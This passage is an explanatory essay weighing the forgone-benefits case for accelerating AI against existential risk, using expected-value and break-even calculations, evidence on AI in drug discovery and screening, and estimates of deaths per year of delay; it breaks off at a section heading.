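# Forgone benefits and the expected-value case for accelerating AI

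## What is the argument from forgone benefits?

The argument from forgone benefits is a case for building advanced artificial intelligence, and for not putting it off, that starts from what people lose while they do without it. A forgone benefit is a good that would have existed, or come sooner, had nobody slowed or stopped AI. In its plainest form the argument runs as follows. The world without advanced AI is not safe. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related and other medical causes. If advanced AI could prevent some of those deaths, then delay has victims too, even if nobody will ever be able to name them, and anyone comparing policies has to count deaths on both sides. (The 170,000 covers every death, including those that no AI could prevent, so it is a ceiling on the daily cost in lives and not an estimate of it.)

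The largest benefits and dangers would come from AI systems that developers are still trying to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Critics most fear existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some specialists think this is quite likely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Advocates of accelerating AI have to show either that the benefits justify a risk of roughly that size or that the risk is smaller.

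### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Opponents of accelerating AI often compare it to Russian roulette. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, accuses governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, describe a game with "a live round in almost every chamber", because they believe nobody can control a system far smarter than people. They recommend a pause and say there is "no hurry to develop superintelligence".

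The roulette image depends on an assumption in that last remark. Someone who declines to play roulette goes home healthy, so the baseline (what happens if nobody takes the gamble) is safe. The prize for playing is also hardly worth having, so even one live round in a hundred chambers would be too many.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects that baseline. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but would give the patient many healthy years if it succeeds. Refusing surgery is also dangerous, so the decision depends on how good the surgeon is, whether a better one will become available, and how long the patient's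 heart will last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom responds that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

The surgery analogy fits each person now alive better than it fits humanity. Every living person is on course to die, but humanity won't die of old age, because new people replace the dead. Unlike a failed operation, which kills one patient, a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone and prevent any future generations. Bostrom's partial reply is that humanity also faces some background existential risk, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear. But it is much less certain that this risk resembles a fatal heart condition than that people die of old age. The surgery and gun analogies also differ on consent, since a surgical patient agrees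 to the operation, whereas Russell objects to private companies pointing the gun at other people.

### Expected value and break-even risk

Both images rely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a merchant can sell a cargo of fruit at home for $10,000 or ship it abroad, where it will sell for $16,000 if it arrives. The ship has a 25% chance of sinking, so shipping has an expected value of 0.75 × $16,000 + 0.25 × $0 = $12,000. That is more than $10,000, so on this measure the merchant should ship the fruit.

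The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the expected gains and losses of going ahead are equal. For the merchant it is the chance of sinking that would bring the voyage down to $10,000, which is 1 − 10,000/16,000, or 37.5%. Now let the fruit be overripe, so that it fetches only $5,000 at home. The ship is no safer and the price abroad has not moved, yet the break-even risk rises to 1 − 5,000/16,000, or about 69%. More generally, if disaster leaves nothing of value:

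break-even risk = 1 − (value of not going ahead ÷ value of success)

Much of the dispute about AI is about how good life would be without it. The tolerable risk is small if life without AI is going well and AI would improve it only modestly, but very large if everyone is dying and AI could stop it. This break-even risk is the level at which the expected harm from developing AI equals the expected benefit, so a high break-even risk is not evidence that the actual risk is low.

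Plain expected value also ignores how the merchant feels about ruin. A merchant whose entire wealth is in that one cargo might sell at home despite the lower expected value, and might be right to. Economists account for this with a risk-aversion coefficient, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption or years of life lose value as a person has more of them. They often also apply a discount rate, which reduces the weight of benefits for each year they are delayed. Both can change the answer for AI, since the hoped-for gains are enormous and many are far off.

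The hazard rate is the chance per year (or month, or day) that a death or catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small hazard rates are easy to underrate. A patient with a 0.3% chance of dying each day will very probably survive the week, but the chance of dying within 180 days is 1 − 0.997¹⁸⁰, or about 42%. This is a state risk, which builds up with time spent in a dangerous condition. A step risk is one that people incur once, by making a transition. If the patient has heart disease, the disease is a state risk and the operation to treat it is a step risk. A patient who waits for a better surgeon accepts more state risk in order to reduce the step risk.

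### What the full calculation needs

Applied to AI, the calculation has six inputs. One is the size of the benefit, counting only benefits that depend on the delayed systems. A ban on superintelligence that still allows medical software forgoes much less than a ban on all AI. Another input is how much sooner the benefit comes. Getting a cure in 2035 instead of 2040 helps only the patients of those five years. A third is the risk that people take by going ahead, which counts against the benefits.

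The risk may also fall with time. The safety-progress rate, written s, is the fraction by which AI risk falls each year of waiting. Suppose the risk is 20% today and s is 10%. Waiting a year reduces the risk to 18% and raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. Waiting is then worthwhile if the delay loses less than 1 − 80/82, or about 2.4%, of the value of success. This threshold rises with s, reaching about 11% if safety work halves the risk in a year. Rivals' actions can change the result, because if a careful developer waits and a careless one does not, the world may lose the benefits forgone during the delay and gain little safety.

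The last input is whose interests count, and it probably affects the result more than any other. On the person-affecting view, as writers in this debate use the term, only the interests of people who already exist count. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too. If only existing people count, each year of delay loses a noticeable share of the total value at stake, because some of them die during that year. Those deaths are a tiny share of the total if all possible future people count as well, so even a slight reduction in existential risk can outweigh them.

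Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Häggström criticises that choice in *Full speed ahead!* because he thinks an author who publishes only the half of the analysis that favours speed is responsible for how policymakers use it, whatever disclaimers come with it. Bostrom did open the forum version with a warning that it leaves out other important factors. The warning is fair, but it is a large concession, because the comparison to surgery holds for readers who share the paper's view of who counts but may fail for others.

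### From 2003 to the dispute over pacing

Bostrom's earlier work, by contrast, is better known for putting safety ahead of speed. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* examined the opportunity cost of delaying technology and concluded that, from the impersonal view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

Twenty years later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the case for speed bluntly to a popular audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but others stopped that AI from existing. He listed car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as causes of death that AI could fix. He called "existential risk" one of the names for a campaign against technology, and attacked the precautionary principle, the rule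 that developers should show a new technology is safe before deploying it.

Andreessen gives no probability of catastrophe, so the manifesto contains only one side of an expected-value calculation. Fortune (2023) made this point, asking about the lives that AI could end and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. The word "murder" is also unnecessary, because an expected-value argument needs only the premise that a death from delay matters as much as any other death. "Murder" adds a charge of intent, and by the same standard a legislator who votes for a smaller medical research budget is a murderer, which hardly anyone believes.

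Later versions of the argument discuss both the benefits and the risks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate both the upside of AI and its risks, though the essay is mostly about the upside. Bostrom's 2026 paper added numbers, including a break-even risk of about 97% for people now alive under one simple set of assumptions.

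In September 2026, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that failing to build AI "deprives humanity of benefits", but asked the industry to slow down. He proposed pacing, which slows capability gains so that safety work can keep up, rather than a pause, which stops them for a time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had responded favourably, but objected to letting the industry set its own pace. The White House pushed back, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia advised, "Run as fast as you can", in remarks that Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relayed from the *Guardian*.

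### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who cites forgone benefits may be arguing for any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that humanity should build superintelligence at all, that nobody should slow its development, or that governments and companies should speed it up.

There is more agreement than the rhetoric suggests about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Yampolskiy called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), arguing that controlling it would require a safety system that never fails. Other advocates of caution don't go that far. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind much of the case for a ban, granted on Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring abundance otherwise out of reach. Yudkowsky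 and Soares, as Bostrom reads them, seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. In the Handelsblatt interview *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said he would require companies to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, which amounts to a delay rather than a permanent ban.

Deciding whether to slow down means comparing the present pace with a slower one, so a person can think AI is well worth building and still want to wait. In the merchant's case, sailing today with the fresh fruit is worth $12,000, which is more than selling it at home. But suppose the storm season ends in two weeks, the chance of sinking then falls from 25% to 5%, and the fruit loses a tenth of its value in the meantime. Waiting is worth 0.95 × $14,400 = $13,680, so the merchant should wait two weeks and then ship the fruit. Amodei's position in 2026 is similar, in that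 he thinks AI is well worth building but favors a slower pace.

An advocate who opposes slowing AI down has to show either that waiting adds too little safety to justify the lost benefits, or that a pause would become permanent. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues the second in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. The post says that AI progress depends heavily on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause probably means a long AI winter, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear strange, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as good as its advocates think. She compares these advocates to someone on fire who objects to being put out for fear of never getting warm again. Grace seems right that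 a society would remember what it had set aside, but her reply is less helpful to the old and the ill, who would not live to see the end of a twenty-year pause.

Supporters of speeding up AI development need a stronger case still, because they have to show that the present pace is too slow and that extra speed would not reduce the time available for safety work. Someone can oppose every proposed pause and still see no reason to subsidise faster development. Andreessen endorses speeding up under the name accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Bostrom's position is harder to classify. He would move quickly until AGI exists and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely, but he denies that his models alone support any particular policy.

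## How much could advanced AI speed up medicine?

The number of lives at stake in delaying AI depends on how much sooner AI would bring effective treatments. The best-known optimistic estimate comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before AI. He predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which biologists could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on a task for weeks, can direct people or laboratory robots to carry out experiments, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

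### Why a century might fit into a decade

Amodei reasons from the "marginal returns to intelligence", his term for how much a task gains from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same. A physicist who lacks data, for example, gains little from being cleverer. He thinks the returns are high for a small class of discoveries in biology, mostly tools for measuring living systems or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that biologists make about one such discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress.

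He believes more talent could raise that rate at least tenfold. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that success depends more on skill than on luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. And because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI researchers could pursue hundreds of them at once.

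Amodei stops at a tenfold speedup because much of biology is hard to accelerate. Cells take time to grow, animal experiments take months, and human ones take years. Biological data are often too noisy to isolate the effect a researcher cares about, and metabolism is so interconnected that changing one part has unpredictable effects elsewhere. Trial rules and people's habits add further delay. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

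The CRISPR example supports only half of this. A cleverer biologist might well have seen CRISPR's use in 1995. But researchers showed in 2012 that it could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023, 11 years later.

Some of Amodei's predictions for particular diseases also go further than a compressed century would. He suggests that cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, and notes that cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2% a year. At that pace, the death rate would be 36% of today's after fifty years and 13% after a hundred (0.98¹⁰⁰). Either would be an enormous gain, but a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years, so he must be expecting better treatments than the trend implies.

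In September 2026, Amodei moved the forecast closer, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, rather than 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. One reason is that he thinks powerful AI is close. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expected it if current trends lasted another year or two. The essay also says that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe. At that speed, a drug approved by September 2036 would have to enter the pipeline by early 2029, and one approved by September 2031 would have had to enter it in early 2024. The forecast therefore requires much faster testing as well as better discoveries. Amodei was more guarded in November, after Anthropic's stock market debut. "At this point, all we have are early results," he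 said, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, and he added that trials would still take time.

### One drug from target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, often a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and refine it until they have a candidate. They test the candidate for toxicity in cells and animals. In Phase 1, doctors give it to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to see whether it is safe. In Phase 2, researchers look for the right dose and early signs of benefit in patients. In Phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Regulators then review the results.

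*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review, gives the industry norm as 3 to 5 years from target to candidate. The table below uses the midpoint of that range, and the midpoint of Amodei's 7 to 8 years for the later stages combined. The split between those later stages is rough. The pass rates are round numbers close to the industry average in the 2010s.

| Stage | Years | Share that pass | What AI could shorten |
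|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 4 | not counted | Most of it |
| Cell and animal safety tests | 1 | not counted | Some animal tests, if regulators accept predictions instead |
| Phase 1 | 1 | 50% | The search for a safe dose |
| Phase 2 | 2 | 30% | Recruitment, but not the course of the disease |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 60% | Recruitment, but not the course of the disease |
| Regulatory review | 1 | 90% | Paperwork and analysis |

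The whole process takes 11.5 years, and about 8% of the candidates that enter human trials become approved drugs (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9). If AI made discovery ten times faster and changed nothing else, the first stage would fall from 4 years to 0.4 and the total to 7.9 years, a cut of 31%. Even instant discovery would cut the total by only 35%.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a much larger saving. In a remark quoted by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) in *AI in Science*, he says that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. But ten years is roughly the length of the entire process, including trials, and design takes up less than half of it.

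Suppose AI also picks targets and molecules so well that 70% of candidates pass Phase 1, 60% pass Phase 2, 80% pass Phase 3 and 95% pass review. A successful drug still takes 7.9 years, but 32 of every 100 candidates succeed instead of 8, so patients get four times as many new drugs from the same number of candidates.

For some diseases, higher success rates would save time too. Alzheimer's researchers, for example, may need to learn why one drug failed before they can design a better one. In the extreme case, they make one attempt at a time, and the average wait for an approved drug is the average length of an attempt divided by its chance of success. An attempt now lasts only 7.47 years on average, because most candidates fail before Phase 3, and has an 8.1% chance of success, so the average wait is 7.47 ÷ 0.081, or about 92 years.

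| | Years for one successful drug | Approved per 100 entering human trials | Average wait if attempts follow one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 11.5 | 8 | 92 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 7.9 | 8 | 48 years |
| Higher success rates | 11.5 | 32 | 28 years |
| Both | 7.9 | 32 | 16 years |

Nobody waits 92 years, because companies work on many candidates at once. But where progress depends on learning from failures, choosing better drugs saves more time than finding drugs ten times faster.

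None of these cases comes near a compressed century, because testing still takes years in each. Amodei expects testing to get faster too. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they could have done it in about two. If testing took one year in total, the example drug would need 1.4 years from target to approval.

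The vaccines are a favourable case, though, because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers needed only a few months to see that vaccinated people were catching it less often. Even if a drug worked perfectly at preventing dementia in healthy 60-year-olds, showing this could take many years unless researchers find an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts who will get ill.

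### What AI has done for patients so far

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, is a good test of these estimates. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from target to drug candidate, which is less than half the industry norm. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, advises caution about that figure because it comes from the company.

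The drug then went through human trials at roughly the usual speed. After safety tests in healthy volunteers, doctors began enrolling patients for a Phase 2a trial in June 2023, and the last patient finished in August 2024. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received the drug in Phase 3, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. That would put approval in 2029 or 2030, at least six years after the first patient enrolled in Phase 2a.

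It is also uncertain whether rentosertib works. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and similar shares of patients had at least one adverse event in every group, from 71% on placebo to 83% on the two higher doses. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 ml (95% confidence interval 11 to 186 ml) in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once. It fell by an average of 20 ml in the 17 patients on placebo (95% confidence interval from a fall of 116 ml to a rise of 76 ml).

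The difference between those two groups is 119 ml. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives it a range of about −11 to 248 ml, so chance could still explain it. The 98 ml is the change within the treated group, although the second review describes it as a significant improvement over placebo. The researchers also looked at three doses and several measures of lung function, which makes one good result by luck more likely. The result is encouraging enough to justify a larger and longer trial, which is all the researchers ask for. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, which discusses the trial, acknowledged that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing.

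The evidence is stronger for AI that reads medical images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. With it, the software determined whether each scan needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot tumours. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to earlier results from the trial reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

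The main outcome was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was large enough to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse by this measure, but not that it was better. It did not report whether fewer women died.

The mammography trial also shows why medical evidence is slow. The last women joined in December 2022 and the final results came out in January 2026, because researchers had to wait about two years to see which cancers the screening had missed. No increase in intelligence would have made those tumours appear sooner. The AI it tested is specialised software, so a ban on superintelligence would leave its benefits intact.

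Working scientists also report that AI saves them more time at the desk than in the laboratory. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let a scientist do about 21% more work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Many also wanted better ways to check AI's output. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reported that AI was helping less in the lab. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and most of the researchers behind it work for Google, which sells AI, though Google has little to gain from reporting a bottleneck.

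Scientists are more optimistic about the future. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But those scientists had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and reading and writing accounted for more than half of their scientific messages. EconoTimes pointed out in *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* that the figure comes from 250 people imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI, and does not measure actual acceleration.

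### Can AI speed up the testing too?

Sceptics doubt that better ideas will shorten drug development by much. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, discusses two AI systems, Co-Scientist and Robin, that did weeks or months of reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis in hours. Robin identified a possible treatment for a leading cause of blindness. But saving several months at the start of an 11-year process brings a drug to patients only several months sooner. The economist Daron Acemoglu goes further and doubts that AI will change science on a large scale within ten years.

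Agrawal and colleagues take a position between Acemoglu's and Amodei's. They treat scientific productivity as the product of four terms: asking questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. If AI improves design tenfold but the extra designs overwhelm the people who test them, the loss in testing partly offsets the gain in design. They also assume that AI will struggle to match human judgment for the next decade or so. Amodei's forecast assumes the opposite, so much of their disagreement with him is about how capable AI will become rather than how medicine works.

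Optimists reply that AI would work on the bottlenecks too. In a forum discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, one contributor doubted that anyone could be confident that most bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided, given how much more thought AI could devote to them than humanity has. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues separately that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

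Amodei suggests that AI could shorten testing by predicting toxicity well enough to replace some animal tests, choosing doses more accurately, and simulating the patients who would otherwise receive a placebo. It could also find surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for a slow outcome such as death. If AI designs drugs that work better, trials can also be smaller. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many patients.

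Rentosertib's history partly supports this reply. Each patient in the Phase 2a trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, but doctors at 22 hospitals and clinics needed nine months to enrol 71 people. Two more years passed between the end of that trial and the first dose in Phase 3. Better organisation and more money could have shortened both delays without any new biology. Surrogate endpoints are riskier, because a drug can improve a measurement without helping patients. Researchers find this out only by running the long trials the surrogate was supposed to replace.

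If administration causes much of the delay, governments can also reduce that delay without building more powerful AI. Regulators could reform trials now and make existing treatments available sooner, with no added risk from superintelligence. People do not forgo a benefit by slowing AI if reform could deliver it by itself. Advocates of speed can answer that reform and better AI would achieve more together than either would alone, which is probably true.

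Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the checking of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. If laboratories and hospitals already have more good ideas than they can test, a one-year pause in developing smarter AI might delay new treatments by much less than a year, because researchers would spend that time working through the backlog. The delay would be longer if the pause held back the systems that would have cleared the backlog.

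Bostrom is less optimistic than Amodei about the near term. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he concedes that systems just short of AGI are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly. The lives saved in his calculation therefore depend mostly on the far more powerful systems that he expects to transform medicine after AGI. Trials of today's AI provide little evidence for or against that expectation.

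### Curing diseases and halting ageing

Curing every major disease would not make people live for centuries. An adult's chance of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years of age, because the body becomes more vulnerable to almost everything. Someone saved from dying of cancer at 75 may die of a stroke or pneumonia a few years later. If medicine halved the death rate at every age, a 68-year-old would have the same risk of dying as a 60-year-old has now, and people would live about eight years longer. Cutting the death rate by 95% at every age would add about 35 years.

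Amodei also predicts that the human lifespan could double to 150. Raising the average lifespan from 75 to 150 through lower death rates alone would require those rates to fall by a factor of more than 600 at every age. Any realistic approach has to slow or reverse ageing itself, so that the yearly risk of death stops doubling.

This greatly affects the break-even risk. If someone can expect 40 more years without advanced AI and every year of life counts equally, halving death rates makes success worth 48 years, and the break-even risk is 1 − 40/48, or 17%. The break-even risk rises to 47% if AI cuts death rates by 95%, and to 65% if it doubles the lifespan to 150. Bostrom's figure of about 97% requires success to be worth about 33 times what people would otherwise have. For this person, that is about 1,300 years, which is more than curing any list of diseases could provide.

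The evidence that medicine can halt ageing is thin. Amodei points out that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that a long life is biologically possible, but not that a drug could give one to an adult human. He also notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. But most of that gain came from preventing childhood deaths, as he acknowledges, and it did little to slow ageing. He extrapolates from the trend because he believes science will find some way to continue it.

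Testing would also be hard, because directly proving that a drug lets people live to 150 would mean waiting until they reached that age. Amodei accepts that researchers might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years and not yet know it. He thinks the most important need may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that shows within months or years whether a treatment is slowing the process. Insilico Medicine's researchers link rentosertib's target to ageing as well as to lung disease, but a 12-week trial of lung function could not show whether the drug slows ageing.

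People alive today might not need a complete solution at once. If an early treatment gave a 70-year-old ten more years, better treatments might arrive in that time and add more. Amodei calls the point at which this process can continue indefinitely "escape velocity", and says there is no guarantee that it is biologically possible.

An advocate of speed can also accept considerable doubt about ageing. Suppose successful AI is certain to cut death rates by 95% but has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,300 years. For the person in the example, the expected value of success is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 1,300, or about 198 years, and the break-even risk is still about 80%. Most of that value comes from the 10% chance of 1,300 years, and it would be far lower for anyone who gives a year of life many centuries from now much less weight than next year.

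## How many lives would a year of delay cost?

The simplest estimate of the lives lost to a year of delay is the number of people who die in a year. At 170,000 deaths a day, that is about 62 million people, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. Other counts are very close. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million. INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations projections, gives 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people for 2026, or 0.77%.

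### The break-even calculation

If AI would end all deaths the moment it arrived, 0.76% of everyone alive would die because of a one-year delay. But if researchers spent that year on safety work, AI might become less likely to kill everyone. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of 8.2 billion people in expectation, or 82 million. For people alive today, a year's delay therefore saves as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the risk by 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.24%.

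No AI would end all deaths at once, so the calculation needs another factor. Let f be the share of a year's deaths that the delayed AI would really have prevented. Then:

fall in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay = f × 0.76 percentage points

| f | Deaths caused by a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 million | 0.76 points (about 1 in 130) |
| 0.5 | 31 million | 0.38 points (about 1 in 260) |
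| 0.1 | 6.2 million | 0.076 points (about 1 in 1,300) |

Because the threshold is in percentage points, it is harder to meet when the risk is small. If f = 0.5 and the risk of extinction is 20%, a year of safety work has to remove only 1.9% of that risk. If the risk is 2%, the same year has to remove 19% of it. If the risk is 0.3%, no delay is worthwhile, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer people than would die as a result of the delay.

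The risk of extinction also limits f. An AI that kills everyone prevents no deaths, so at Irving's 50% chance of extinction, f cannot be more than about 0.5, however good the medicine would be if things went well. People who think AI is very dangerous should therefore accept a delay for a smaller gain in safety than people who think it is nearly safe.

### When the deaths would happen

A pause would mostly harm people who die after it, shortly before AI-developed treatments become available. Most people who die during the pause would have died without it, because the AI that might have saved them doesn't exist yet and its treatments would take years to reach patients. Multiplying 170,000 by the length of the pause wrongly suggests that these people are its victims.

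A lag of this kind doesn't necessarily change how many deaths a year of delay causes, though it changes who dies. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, its treatments prevent half of all deaths from 2040, and better ones prevent the other half from 2045. If AGI and both sets of treatments come a year late, the treatments start in 2041 and 2046. The delay then causes half of the deaths that occur in 2040 without treatment and half of those in 2045, which together make one full year of deaths. The total would be the same if the treatments took 30 years to spread, except that the yearly number of deaths is rising.

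This result assumes that every later step slips by a full year. If a backlog of untested drugs keeps researchers busy during the pause, treatments might slip by only three months, and f would be a quarter as large. A long lag also gives other researchers more time to find the same treatments without the delayed AI, which lowers f further.

### Lives or years of life

Counting deaths gives the same weight to a newborn and a 90-year-old, so an alternative is to count the years of life each person loses. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive at about 40 years, so the average person would lose at least that many to extinction. If the people whom AI medicine saves gain 20 years each, someone who dies because of delay loses half as many years as someone who dies in an extinction, and the threshold at f = 1 falls from 0.76 to 0.38 percentage points. If they gain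 only ten years each, it falls to 0.19 percentage points.

The ten-year figure will become more realistic as the world ages. The United Nations projects that more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or over by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995.

A cure for ageing would undo this adjustment. In Bostrom's simplest model, success keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An 85-year-old would then lose as much by missing the treatment as a young adult would, and the threshold would return to 0.76 points. Counting years therefore weakens the case for hurrying towards better cancer drugs, but barely affects the case for hurrying towards a cure for ageing, which is the benefit with the least evidence behind it.

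### What lowers f

Even very large medical advances can leave f well below 1. Our World in Data's *Causes of death globally* attributes 18% of deaths in 2019 to cancer, so an AI that cured every cancer and did nothing else would have an f of 0.18. Delaying that AI by a year would lead to about 11 million deaths it would have prevented, and the delay would be justified if it reduced extinction risk by 0.14 percentage points.

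If a pause on superintelligence doesn't restrict specialised medical AI, and that AI would have found half of the cancer cures anyway, f drops to 0.09. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing might come from specialised systems or from medicine that doesn't use AI, and that such a breakthrough could make a much longer wait worthwhile.

The number of lives saved also depends on access, since even a perfectly effective treatment prevents only a fifth of the deaths if it reaches a fifth of the people who need it. In replies to readers of the forum version of the paper, Bostrom said it would be hard for expensive treatments for ageing to make much difference worldwide.

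Many deaths could be prevented without new science. In INED's projections for 2026, 25.9 of every 1,000 babies worldwide die before their first birthday, compared with 4.6 in Northern America. With about 133 million births a year, matching the Northern American rate everywhere would save about 2.8 million babies annually. That is less than 5% of all deaths, but if the average death takes away 20 years of life, these deaths account for about a sixth of all the years lost. Governments could save many of these children with vaccines, clean water and trained midwives, which carry no risk of extinction.

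Accelerationists reply that governments aren't doing this on nearly the scale needed, and have had decades to do it. They are right about f, because it depends on what will happen during a delay, and a vaccine saves lives only if someone delivers it. Bostrom makes a similar point about alternatives to superintelligence. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would lengthen the best delay for people now alive. But he finds that longevity research has moved slowly and that almost nobody signs up for cryonics.

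The reply also creates a problem for the accelerationists. If the world has failed to get cheap, proven treatments to the poorest countries, it may well be slow to get AI's treatments there too, which would lower f. To keep f high, they have to claim that AI would make treatments much easier to deliver as well as to discover. A superintelligence that ran factories and clinics might make delivery much easier, but a system that only designed drugs would not.

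### The dispute over 1% a year

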